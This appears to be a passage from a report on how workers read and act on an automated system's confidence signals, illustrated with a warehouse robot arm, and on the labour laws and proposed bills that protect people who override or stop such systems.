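|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 15 | €20 |
| 100 | 11 | 89 | 9 | €67 |
| 300 | 15 | 285 | 5 | €250 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 0 | €700 |

Each step down the table catches more faults but costs more. If an average fault costs 100 euros, flagging 100 picks is worthwhile and flagging 300 is not. For loads worth 500 euros, flagging 300 is worthwhile. No single threshold suits both cases, so the system should adjust the threshold to the load if it can read the label. Reducing both false alerts and missed faults requires a score that better separates good picks from bad ones.

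The calculation assumes that the worker checks every alert. But people who get many false alerts respond to fewer of them, or respond more slowly, which is known as alarm fatigue. This is fairly sensible when eight alerts in nine are false. As an example with invented response rates, suppose the worker checks 90% of alerts when there are 20 in a shift, 70% when there are 100, and 20% when there are 300, or one every 96 seconds. They would then catch 4.5, 7.7 and 3 faults on average. If attention falls fast enough, adding alerts reduces the number of faults caught.

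A weak signal makes the problem much worse. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if their models flagged placements whenever uncertainty was above its median, they would flag 57% to 68% of wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of correct ones. At those rates, the sorting arm would produce 400 to 470 false alerts a shift, roughly one a minute, while flagging 11 to 14 faults.

The depot can interrupt workers less often without hiding the arm's uncertainty. The arm can first try to resolve it by taking a second picture or testing its grip. The depot can also keep sound for the 20 most uncertain picks and use a silent light for the other 80. Conference slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, cite a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada for the guideline that systems should show people a cue about trust only when their trust clearly needs correcting. This requires the system to estimate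 workers' trust, for example from how often they ignore alerts that turn out to be right.

Showing fewer alerts is also risky, because workers may assume that unflagged picks are safe. Nine of the depot's faults are among those picks, so the screen should never label an unflagged pick "OK".

### Accepting what nobody can check

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. Poelitz and colleagues studied it with 210 people, who read recorded conversations from the puzzle and judged whether the AI had placed the right piece. It had done so only about 36% of the time. The researchers varied what the participants had to go on:

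| Information available | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with doubt expressed about some wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

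With only the usual message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A plain description of the piece helped considerably because people could compare it with the piece they had asked for, even though the AI sounded no less confident. At the depot, the screen could similarly show "padded envelope, cart 4". A worker who sees cart 7 on the label could then catch the mistake even if the arm's confidence is 99%.

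The 36% is a best case because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and placed the expressions of doubt accordingly, which no real system could do. In the more realistic version, doubt depended on the model's own uncertainty, and false alarms made participants less likely to accept correct moves. They accepted 49% of the correct moves about which the AI expressed doubt, compared with 87% when it described the same moves without doubt. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly aimed doubt can do more harm than good. The data support this only weakly, since the overall differences between this version and the plain description were not statistically significant. Participants were also judging recordings, so their mistakes had no consequences.

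### When a wrong prediction displaces good judgement

People can also follow a wrong prediction even when they have the information to reject it. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the vital signs, or with both.

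*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The scale measures how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Presumably, a fall of 100% means that the ratings no longer separated them at all, and a larger fall means that participants worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

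Participants had handled some of these cases with ease when they worked without AI. Adding annotations that might have helped people check the prediction made no significant difference. Morey and colleagues suggest that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't think participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the machine. The worst figures come from the most misleading predictions, so they don't describe an average shift. Morey and colleagues promote the testing method they used, which gives them some interest in striking results. Still, a worker who sees "99%" before looking at the parcel may see a good grip because they expect one.

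Agarwal and colleagues found almost the opposite. When their AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers traced this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, and found that people gave about the right weight to the AI's predictions. The researchers attributed at least 7.7% of the wrong answers to errors in combining the two sources. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as other researchers had warned they might, but this had little effect on accuracy.

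The best policy in that experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. The sorting arm could do the same by calling the worker only for the 100 doubtful picks. But nobody would then catch the nine faults in the confident group, one of which might involve a heavy box above a colleague. The worker therefore also needs to be able to stop picks the AI is confident about.

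An earlier study of pilots suggests that case-by-case information can help with both kinds of error. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether continually updated information about a system's confidence helped pilots more than knowing only its overall reliability. The system was a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft in flight. According to the NDIA slides, the display showed the system's current confidence and its recent history, and it brought pilots' trust closer to the level the system's performance justified. At the sorting arm, a trend could reveal a problem that a single figure can't. For example, a drop in confidence from 99% to 93% over twenty similar boxes may mean that the camera lens is dirty.

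### Letting the more confident party decide

A designer could have the system compare a person's confidence with the machine's and adopt the more confident judgement, rather than asking the person to weigh the machine's confidence. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, tested this with 100 people, then excluded 20 who were inattentive or scored below 65%. In each of 100 trials, participants steered two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which one responded with less delay. They answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer.

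The AI was right 70% of the time for all 80 participants. For 42 of them, its confidence tended to be higher when it was right, and for the other 38, its confidence was nearly uninformative. (The study's term for this is calibration, but its measure is closer to separation.) Participants who saw the informative confidence changed a wrong answer to a right one about four times as often as the reverse. In the other group, the two kinds of change were almost equally common.

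With the informative AI, adopting the more confident answer was about 4 percentage points more accurate than leaving the final choice to the person. It was also about 4.5 points more accurate with the informative AI than with the uninformative one. These differences are more useful than the accuracy levels, because Nguyen and colleagues report both 64% and 75% for what reads as the same condition. They also report that, with the uninformative AI, always following the more accurate partner did slightly better than following the more confident one, but their test statistic is too small to support a real difference.

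This rule would be a poor way to decide whether to stop the arm. The arm shows 99% confidence for 900 picks a shift, so a worker who is 90% sure that a bag is about to tear would be overruled. In their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues also assumed that the person and the AI had the same information, which they list as a limitation. Workers on a real floor often see things that the camera doesn't. The rule might suit a minor, reversible choice, such as which of two carts has more room.

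### Why the results conflict

The same habit could explain why the nurses seem too trusting and the fact-checkers too sceptical. Someone who always settles halfway between their own view and the machine's will look too sceptical when the machine is right and too trusting when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' AI was calibrated, so following its confident predictions usually led to the right answer. Morey and colleagues deliberately studied cases where the AI misled people.

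People's own information also matters. The puzzle participants who saw only a vague message had almost nothing to check it against, and they did much better once they could see the board. Time probably matters too, although these experiments don't isolate its effect. Poelitz and colleagues' participants took a median of 24 minutes and could reread the conversation. A worker with three seconds is more likely to do nothing, which at the sorting arm lets the pick go ahead.

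Practice with feedback may explain much of the rest. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's answers to 50 questions about which colour of moving dots was more common, and judged whether each answer was right. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. After each judgement, participants found out whether they had been correct. The group with an overconfident AI judged correctly on 55% of the first ten questions and 87% of the last ten. The whole experiment took about nine minutes.

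Another group had a reversed signal, where high confidence usually meant a wrong answer. The group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members still hadn't learned the pattern in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in the other groups. An employer can therefore probably train people to adjust for a robot arm whose confidence signal is always somewhat too high, but should replace a display whose signal is reversed.

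Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with two numbers. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to differences in confidence. Someone who takes every figure at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. At the start, *b* averaged about 0.6, so people treated a stated 50% as about 65%. In the group with the overconfident AI, *b* fell to −1.9 and *w* rose to nearly 3, so by the end they treated a stated confidence of about two thirds as 50%.

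Two workers can therefore misread the same screen for different reasons. One trusts the arm too much at every confidence level and needs to see how often it fails. The other treats cases rated 95% and 99% as the same and needs to see the two groups side by side.

### From a screen study to a factory floor

None of these experiments put people beside a working industrial robot, partly for safety reasons. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a study in which researchers interrupted a simulated robot to ask people how they understood it. When 15 people used a real arm, the researchers dropped those questions because stopping the arm in mid-movement would have disrupted the task and raised safety risks.

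The experiments differ from the sorting arm most in how often the machine is wrong. The AI was wrong in 30% of Nguyen and colleagues' trials, 50% of Li and Steyvers' and about 64% of the moves in the puzzle study. The sorting arm is wrong in 2% of picks. Since people pay less attention to a machine that is rarely wrong, the experiments' acceptance rates don't predict what the arm's workers will do. Workers' attention also fades over an eight-hour shift in a way that it can't in a nine-minute experiment.

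The workplace can also make signals harder to notice. A worker carrying a box may not be looking at the screen, and a beep may be hard to hear over conveyors and forklifts. Some of Luo and colleagues' participants found the car's display harder to read from the side, and a screen fixed at one end of a belt would have the same problem. But workers also have some advantages over people at a computer, because they can see the parcel, hear the vacuum slip and learn over months how this particular arm behaves.

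The direction of several findings probably carries over to the factory floor. Badly aimed warnings are likely to make people doubt good picks there too, and showing what the arm is about to do should help them catch its mistakes. Only a trial at the arm itself can measure how large these effects are.

### Training people to read the signal

Workers won't learn the signal quickly just by doing the job. Li and Steyvers' participants saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. The sorting arm averages one fault in 50 picks, and it takes more than a shift to reach 25 faults. Feedback is also slow, because a parcel on the wrong cart may go unnoticed until it has left the building.

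Confident errors deserve particular attention. In Li and Steyvers' model, people with an overconfident AI adjusted their baseline trust more strongly after its errors than after its successes. With the reversed signal, those who eventually learned it adjusted their sensitivity to confidence about 30 times as fast after errors as those who didn't. The depot's arm makes about nine errors a shift at 99% confidence, and a worker may notice only a few of them. A short course can supply the rest from recordings:

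1. **Explain the figure.** The trainer says which outcome it predicts and that a higher figure means fewer faults. The trainer also makes clear that it doesn't show whether it is safe to reach in.
2. **Show successes and failures at each level.** The worker watches 40 clips from the 99% group and 40 from the 95% group, half of them failures. After each one they decide whether to let the arm carry on, and then see the outcome at once.
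3. **Give the true rates.** Half the clips were failures, including 20 confident errors, so the worker could leave expecting far too many faults. The trainer explains that the arm really fails 1 time in 100 in the first group and about 1 time in 9 in the second.
4. **Show a normal mix.** A further 100 clips contain about ten doubtful picks and two faults. At three seconds each they take five minutes, and the worker experiences how long nothing goes wrong.
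5. **Practise the response at the arm.** Using worthless parcels, the worker pauses, rejects and stops at full speed. At least one fault should occur while the screen shows 99%, and at least one exercise should begin with "no estimate". (Drills of this kind can later test the whole arrangement.)

The experiment supports immediate feedback, but it took place in a single session, so it can't show how long the learning lasts. Its signal was also unusually informative, because an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Workers with a weaker signal will probably need more examples, and a refresher after a few months seems sensible.

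The employer should also repeat the second and third steps with new recordings after every model update. An update can change what "95%" means, so the most experienced workers, who have learned to correct for the old model's tendencies, may misread the new one.

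## Legal protection for workers who override or stop a system

Even a worker who reads the arm's signal perfectly will make many false stops, because it is worth stopping to save a valuable load even when the risk is small. A legal right to stop does little for this worker if the employer may punish them for false stops. The test for each law is therefore how it treats a worker who had a good reason to intervene but was wrong.

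General safety law protects people who get away from danger or act to prevent it, whatever machine is involved. A few newer rules specifically cover overriding automated systems, but most apply to hospitals or to platforms such as delivery apps.

### Getting away from danger, or stopping it

The International Labour Organization's Convention 155, a 1981 treaty on safety at work, requires countries that ratify it to protect workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation that they have reasonable justification to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Each country decides how to provide this protection. The United States has not ratified the convention.

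Article 8 of the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work protects workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. A second rule in the article fits pressing a stop button much better. It lets workers act on their own when anyone is in serious and imminent danger and they cannot reach their superior. The employer may not put them at a disadvantage for doing so unless they were careless or negligent.

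Section 44 of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 addresses mistakes more explicitly. It protects workers who take appropriate steps to keep themselves or others safe from a danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. A tribunal judges those steps by what the worker knew and what advice and facilities they had at the time. The employer has a defence if it shows that the steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have treated the worker the same way.

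In the United States, section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under the Act. A Labor Department regulation extends this protection to some employees who refuse to work. The employee must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. The danger of death or serious injury must look real to a reasonable person, and there must be too little time to bring in the authorities. Where possible, the employee must also have first asked the employer to fix the problem.

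The Supreme Court upheld that regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a mesh screen below an overhead conveyor, twelve days after a colleague fell through it and died. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. The Court noted that the regulation gives employees no power to order the employer to fix a hazard or to clear other people from the area. It also warned that employees who rely on the regulation risk dismissal if a court later finds they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

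| Law | Danger required | Covers pressing a stop button? | If there was no real danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 155 | Imminent and serious, to the worker's own life or health | Not clearly, because it protects leaving | Still applies if the worker had reasonable justification | Each country decides |
| EU Directive 89/391, Article 8 | Serious and imminent, to anyone | Yes, if the worker cannot reach their superior | Depends on national law | Each country decides |
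| UK Employment Rights Act, section 44 | Serious and imminent in the worker's reasonable belief, to anyone | Yes | Still applies if the belief was reasonable | A tribunal can award compensation, and dismissing an employee for it is automatically unfair |
| US section 11(c) and its regulation | Death or serious injury, as a reasonable person would see it | Not clearly, because it protects refusing to expose oneself | Still applies if the refusal was reasonable and in good faith | The Labor Department can sue for reinstatement and back pay if the employee complains within 30 days |

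Suppose the depot worker sees a colleague's sleeve touch the belt, hits the emergency stop, and then finds that the sleeve was never stuck. In Britain, the worker has a strong case, because the belief was reasonable and pressing the button was an obvious way to protect the colleague. Elsewhere in Europe, the outcome may depend on national law, because Article 8 refers to danger but does not mention mistaken belief. However, its exception for carelessness suggests that a worker who took care but was mistaken should not be put at a disadvantage.

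An American worker would have to argue that stopping the belt was a refusal to expose themselves to danger, which is hard to argue when the danger was to somebody else. Reporting the danger to the supervisor straight away would help. Section 11(c) also protects good-faith safety complaints to an employer, so the report may be better protected than the stop.

Suppose a box of glassware tilts under the suction cups with nobody near it. The worker stops the arm, and the box turns out to be secure. None of the four laws protects the worker, because the worker was worried only about the load. Most stops at the depot are like this, prompted by torn labels, double picks and doubtful grips. For these stops, the worker depends on the employment contract, a collective agreement or a law written for automated systems.

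### EU rules for people who oversee automated systems

The EU has one rule that expressly protects people who override software. It is in the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which applies to digital labour platforms. These platforms, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery companies, use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. Article 10 requires them to employ enough people to oversee the effects of these decisions. The overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions". They receive "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing this work.

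Article 10 of the directive protects an employee of a delivery company who reinstates a courier after the software has suspended them, but not a courier who ignores a route the app proposed. Couriers have other rights under the directive. For instance, only a human may decide to close their account, and if they ask for a decision to be reviewed, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Article 10 does not cover the depot worker, because the depot is not a platform and the robot arm makes decisions about parcels, not people.

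Article 10 protects overseers for carrying out their function, regardless of whether a particular override was correct. A worker who should stop a system at a 2% risk needs this protection because most of those stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. But the article sets no burden of proof and no level of compensation. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses that date, an overseer at a private company generally cannot sue the company on the basis of the directive alone.

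Article 26 of the AI Act applies more widely but gives the overseer less protection. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems, including employers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and tell workers and their representatives before using it at work.

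The AI Act lists almost the same requirements for overseers as the Platform Work Directive, but it has no provision protecting them from dismissal. A company that dismissed an overseer for overriding the system might have trouble proving that it had given them real authority. A regulator could penalise the company for that, but Article 26 gives the overseer no right to reinstatement. The Act does extend the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, so an overseer who reports illegal use of a system is better protected than one who only overrides it.

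EU law has a precedent for the protection that AI overseers lack. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for performing their tasks. The argument for protecting AI overseers in the same way is that they too have to tell an employer things it would prefer not to hear. One objection is that a company has one data protection officer but may have hundreds of overseers, some of whom will be bad at the job. However, the protection covers only the performance of the task, so an employer could still dismiss an overseer for sleeping through a shift.

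Like Article 14, Article 26 does not apply yet, and many sorting arms will fall outside it. But the AI Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance among its high-risk uses, so Article 26 could cover a program that ranks the depot's staff by how often they stop the arm, even though it doesn't cover the arm.

### The Right to Override Act

The most detailed proposed law on this subject is the *Right to Override Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill published by Senator Edward Markey's office. If passed, it would cover licensed health professionals, from surgeons to home health aides, and insurers' staff who decide what a health plan pays for. It would probably not cover a hospital porter who works beside a delivery robot.

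The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output of a clinical decision support system, software that produces predictions or recommendations for care. Employers would have to let professionals override such a system promptly when the professionals judge it appropriate for the patient, or when the law requires it. The test is the professional's judgement at the time of the override, so an employer could not rely only on how the case turned out.

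The bill would bar employers from taking an "adverse employment action" against someone because of a permitted override. It lists eleven kinds, including dismissal, a bad performance review, a retaliatory investigation, lost training and a more burdensome work schedule. The last kind covers any other action or inaction that leaves the person materially worse off. Moving the depot worker to night shifts after a third stop would count as an adverse action.

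The bill also restricts override data, which records when people followed the system and when they departed from it. A nurse who knows that her manager has a list ranking staff by their overrides may follow the software just to stay off the top of it. Employers could not share override data about a specific professional, or about a group small enough for its members to be identified, except to tell patients about decisions in their care or for legal proceedings. Employers could still review how well the software performs.

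The bill restricts "sharing" the records without defining the term, so it isn't clear whether a head nurse who opens them herself and adjusts the rota has shared anything. Restricting the records could also hide a doctor who overrides correct warnings every day. The bill still lets patients and courts examine such a case after harm has occurred, but makes it harder for colleagues to notice it beforehand.

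Each employer would need a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union. It would meet at least every three months, advise on the override policy and report on how the policy works. The employer would have to review the committee's findings but would not have to follow them.

A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department or sue. The bill's main remedies are:

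- A court could award actual losses, including back pay, or up to three times the damages.
- It could add between $5,000 and $20,000 for each adverse action over an override, and between $10,000 and $100,000 for each act of retaliation against someone who complained or helped an investigation.
- It could temporarily reinstate the worker while the case was still running.
- The Labor Department could fine the employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations.
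- An employment contract could not force the worker into private arbitration or stop them from suing jointly with colleagues.

For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the burden of proof from a law protecting airline whistleblowers. The worker must show that the override was a contributing factor in the employer's action against them. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The bill's rules on private lawsuits do not mention this burden, so a court might apply a stricter test to workers who sue.

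The bill would not protect a professional from a malpractice or negligence claim if their override harms a patient, so a doctor could keep their job and still owe the patient damages.

### What California signed and what it vetoed

California came closer to enacting legal protection for workers who override or stop a system. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that on 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several AI bills that unions had asked for and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. The unions won on seven of their nine bills.

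One of the signed bills, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, health facilities and doctors must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. They may not let AI perform functions reserved for licensed professionals. The Medical Board and other professional boards enforce the law, treating violations as unprofessional conduct. A hospital that disciplined staff for every override would probably struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps, but a complaint to a licensing board would not restore shifts that a nurse had lost for overriding the system.

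SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers employers in general. It bars them from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone. A human must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or a supervisor's review. Governor Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025, calling its rules too broad (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025).

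SB 947 would stop a company at a Californian depot from dismissing a worker solely because a program had flagged them for stopping a robot arm too often. But a supervisor could confirm from the log that the worker had made 18 stops in a shift, then write a review recommending dismissal. The bill regulates the evidence an employer needs and leaves open whether frequent stops are an acceptable reason for dismissal.

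AB 2575 would have protected workers who provide direct patient care and use professional judgement. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), an employer could not retaliate against them "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," a clinical decision support system. An earlier version also required a notice telling workers that they were authorised to override, according to an analysis from the California Legislature (2026). This requirement is not in the final text.

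Holland & Knight report that Newsom objected to the retaliation rule because he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment law, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes the objection about medical expertise similarly.

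#### The "solely" test

An employer rarely acts for only one reason, which probably explains the first objection. Suppose a nurse overrides the software three times in a month and arrives late twice, and the hospital then moves her to night shifts. Her claim fails under a "solely" test if the lateness played any part in the move, even if the overrides mattered far more. Under the "but-for" test that OSHA applies to section 11(c), she has to show that the hospital would not have moved her without the overrides. The contributing-factor test in the Senate bill is the easiest for her to meet. Once she shows that the overrides played some part, the hospital has to prove that it would have moved her for the lateness alone, for instance by pointing to colleagues it moved for the same reason.

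The test Newsom called impractical is therefore also the least favourable to workers. Replacing it with a contributing-factor test would make cases easier to prove, but hospitals would surely object more strongly.

SB 947, which Newsom signed, contains a similar limit. L.A. Times' *These new California laws test whether we still set the national agenda* (2026) describes the rule as a bar on "solely" using automated systems to discipline or dismiss employees. In SB 947 the word applies to the evidence the employer used, which an inspector can check in a file, whereas in AB 2575 it applied to the employer's motive, which is much harder to establish.

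#### The Labor Commissioner's role

The final text of AB 2575 addresses the objection about expertise by having the Commissioner decide only whether the employer had retaliated. Courts and licensing bodies would still decide whether the worker had met the standard of care, and the Commissioner's decision would not settle any malpractice case.

This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Officials who investigate retaliation often look at timing, how the employer treated other people, and whether its explanation changed, none of which requires medical knowledge. But if a hospital claims that it dismissed a nurse because her override was dangerous, the Commissioner has to decide whether the hospital really believed that, which is hard without forming some view of how dangerous the override was. A revised bill could provide for an independent clinical expert to advise on that danger.

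National Nurses United, a nurses' union that supported the bill, argued before the veto that workers need to be able to reject unsafe AI outputs without fear of retaliation, and that developers and deployers should not easily escape accountability. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation and another supporter, told Johnson after the veto that there was still work to do "to regulate AI in healthcare and demand human oversight".

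Groups representing doctors and employers opposed the bill, including the California Medical Association, the California Hospital Association and the state's Chamber of Commerce, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The California Hospital Association objected in its *Bill Tracker* that the bill would have prohibited hospitals from taking adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". That overstates the final text, which preserved workers' duties to meet the standard of care and follow the employer's written procedures. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for breaching those duties, but it could not have created a duty to obey the software, because the bill excluded any policy that required workers to accept the software's output.

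### When the nearest worker absorbs the blame

AB 2575 also dealt with who is liable when nobody overrides a system that is wrong. The person closest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failure, even though they had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the person shields the system and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

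In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not brake in time. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame, but her job was to watch a system that rarely needed her, which people do badly.

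A company sued for damages can argue that a worker's failure to override its system was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the causal link between the company's conduct and the harm. Suppose dosing software recommends ten times the right dose, a nurse follows it, and a court puts the patient's losses at $1 million. If the court accepts that the nurse's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, the developer pays nothing.

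AB 2575 would have barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software. The developer could still have presented evidence that it had clearly warned of the software's limits, or that the nurse or the hospital shared the fault. If the jury had put 60% of the fault on the developer, its share would have been $600,000. The bar would not have applied to malpractice suits against the licensed professionals themselves.

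California already prohibits developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without AB 2575, a company can still blame the person who was supposed to check the AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom's veto message does not discuss this part of the bill, so it is unclear whether he objected to it. He may have had to veto the whole bill because of the retaliation rule.

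The argument for such a bar is strongest when the worker had no realistic chance to catch the error. If the sorting arm drops a box on a driver during a pick it rated at 99% confidence, the supplier should not avoid paying because the worker failed to press a button within three seconds. The argument is weaker if the screen displayed a clear warning and the worker ignored it, but comparative fault can address that.

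### Protecting people who follow the system

AB 2575 would have protected reliance on the software as well as overrides of it, whereas the Senate bill's ban on adverse employment actions covers only overrides. This difference affects how a worker who fears for their job will behave:

| What the employer protects | The safest choice for the worker's job |
|---|---|
| Only following the system | Let doubtful picks go |
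| Only overriding it | Stop at the slightest doubt |
| Both | Follow the instruction on when to stop |
| Neither | Do whatever the current supervisor punishes less |

Protecting workers only when they override the arm could become expensive at the depot. A worker who might lose their job over any missed fault has a reason to pause even the 900 picks with a 99% confidence rating. At 5 euros a pause, pausing them all would cost 4,500 euros a shift and catch nine faults, or 500 euros per fault. A doctor may similarly order an unnecessary scan because nobody would criticise them for being careful.

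The objection to protecting workers who rely on a system is that it gives them an excuse to stop thinking. A worker who sees smoke coming from the gripper should not be able to justify carrying on because the screen showed 99% confidence. AB 2575 dealt with this by preserving the duty to exercise independent professional judgement. Warehouse workers have no professional standard of care, so an agreement has to provide a substitute. It could protect anyone who follows the system within its operating limits, unless they noticed clear signs of danger and ignored them.

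### A clause for a law or collective agreement

No current law covers the depot worker who stops the arm to save a box of glassware, but the employer and a union can agree on a rule themselves. The AI Act expressly leaves room for collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. Drawing on the laws and bills above, a clause might read:

1. Anyone may stop the system, and anyone authorised to do so may override it in other ways, if they honestly believe that it is making a mistake or may hurt someone. This applies even if they turn out to be wrong.
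2. The employer will not put anyone at a disadvantage for such a stop or override, for reporting a concern, or for following the system within its operating limits when they had noticed no sign of danger.
3. Everyone whose work is interrupted receives normal pay, including their average output bonus, until work resumes.
4. If a worker shows that a stop or override contributed to a disadvantage, the employer must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without it.
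5. The employer suspends the disputed measure while the case is pending. If the worker wins, the employer reverses it and pays any lost earnings plus a fixed sum.
6. The employer does not use records of an individual's stops or overrides for appraisal or discipline, except to investigate specific evidence of deliberate misuse.

The first term, good faith, requires only that the worker honestly believed something was wrong. British and American law also require the belief to be reasonable. That is sensible when the worker has time to think, but after a three-second decision it can lead to a long argument about whether a box looked tilted. Under the honest-belief standard, an arbitrator also never has to decide whether the arm really was failing, which avoids most of the problem that Newsom saw with the Labor Commissioner.

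If an honest but very nervous worker stops the arm 50 times a shift, the employer can fairly respond with more training, or with a different job at the same pay if the worker agrees. The honest-belief standard is too generous for takeovers, because a clumsy takeover can injure a colleague. For takeovers, the clause could require a reasonable belief and completion of the practical test. Hospitals would also need a stricter standard for clinical overrides, since an honest but incompetent override can kill a patient.

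**Pay.** The men in the *Whirlpool* case lost six hours' wages, and the Supreme Court noted that the regulation does not require employers to pay people who refuse dangerous work. But French law forbids sanctions and wage deductions when workers withdraw from a situation they had reasonable grounds to consider a grave and imminent danger. A clause for the depot also has to cover bonuses. If staff earn 5 cents extra per parcel, a half-hour halt costs each person on the line about 3 euros. Even that small loss would give several colleagues a reason to resent whoever pressed the button.

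**Burden of proof.** The employer has the shift plans, the emails and the records of how it treated other people, so it can explain its decision more easily than the worker can disprove that explanation. British law already requires the employer to show the ground on which it acted. Under the fourth term, the worker must still provide some evidence, such as a move to night shifts two days after a stop, so that not every rota change leads to a dispute.

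The clause should include a fixed sum because many penalties cost the worker little money. A worker moved to night shifts as a penalty may even earn more, so compensation for lost wages would be zero and few people would bother to complain. The $5,000 minimum in the Senate bill would address the same problem. The clause should also allow more time to complain than the 30 days in section 11(c), because a worker who stops a system in March may not be penalized until a poor review in December. The period should start when the worker learns of the penalty, and six months would be reasonable.

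## Why workers hesitate to stop a system, and what changes that

Workers learn within days what happens to them when they stop a system, and most of these consequences break no rule. An agreement can forbid an employer to move the depot worker to night shifts for stopping the arm, but it can't keep a supervisor from sighing or colleagues from looking at the clock.

### What stopping costs over one shift

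Suppose each stop at the depot halts the arm for three minutes, in which it would have handled about six parcels. The six people on the line each earn a 30-euro bonus if the line sorts 950 parcels in the shift. The arm can handle 1,000, so the line can lose 50 parcels, or about eight stops, and still earn the bonus.

A team bonus for meeting a target discourages stops most when the line is only just on target, however doubtful the pick. Suppose a worker stops a robot arm twice in the first hour, and nobody minds. By the fifth stop, the colleagues loading carts have stood idle for a total of 15 minutes and have started to ask what is wrong. The shift lead, who has a lorry waiting, is short with the worker. After the eighth stop, one more would make the line miss its target and cost the worker and five colleagues a combined 180 euros. A bag then sags under the suction cups, but the worker doesn't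 stop the arm. If the team had already lost the bonus, a stop would have cost them nothing.

At the end of the shift, the log lists eight stops with times and the worker's number, and perhaps five are marked "no fault found". It omits the faults the worker let through. A customer will find the broken goods next week, and nobody will connect them with this worker. A colleague who never stops the arm therefore looks better in the log.

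The depot can replace an agency worker by asking the agency to send somebody else. It doesn't need to dismiss or discipline anyone, and the worker may never learn why they were replaced.

These costs change the stopping rule. For the depot, stopping to save a 2,000-euro load is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 2%. The worker also weighs their own losses. If a stop costs them the equivalent of 5 euros in bonus and bad feeling, and a damaged load costs them an unpleasant conversation that they would pay 20 euros to avoid, their own threshold is

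$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a stop to the worker}}{\text{cost of a fault to the worker}} = \frac{5}{20} = 0.25$$

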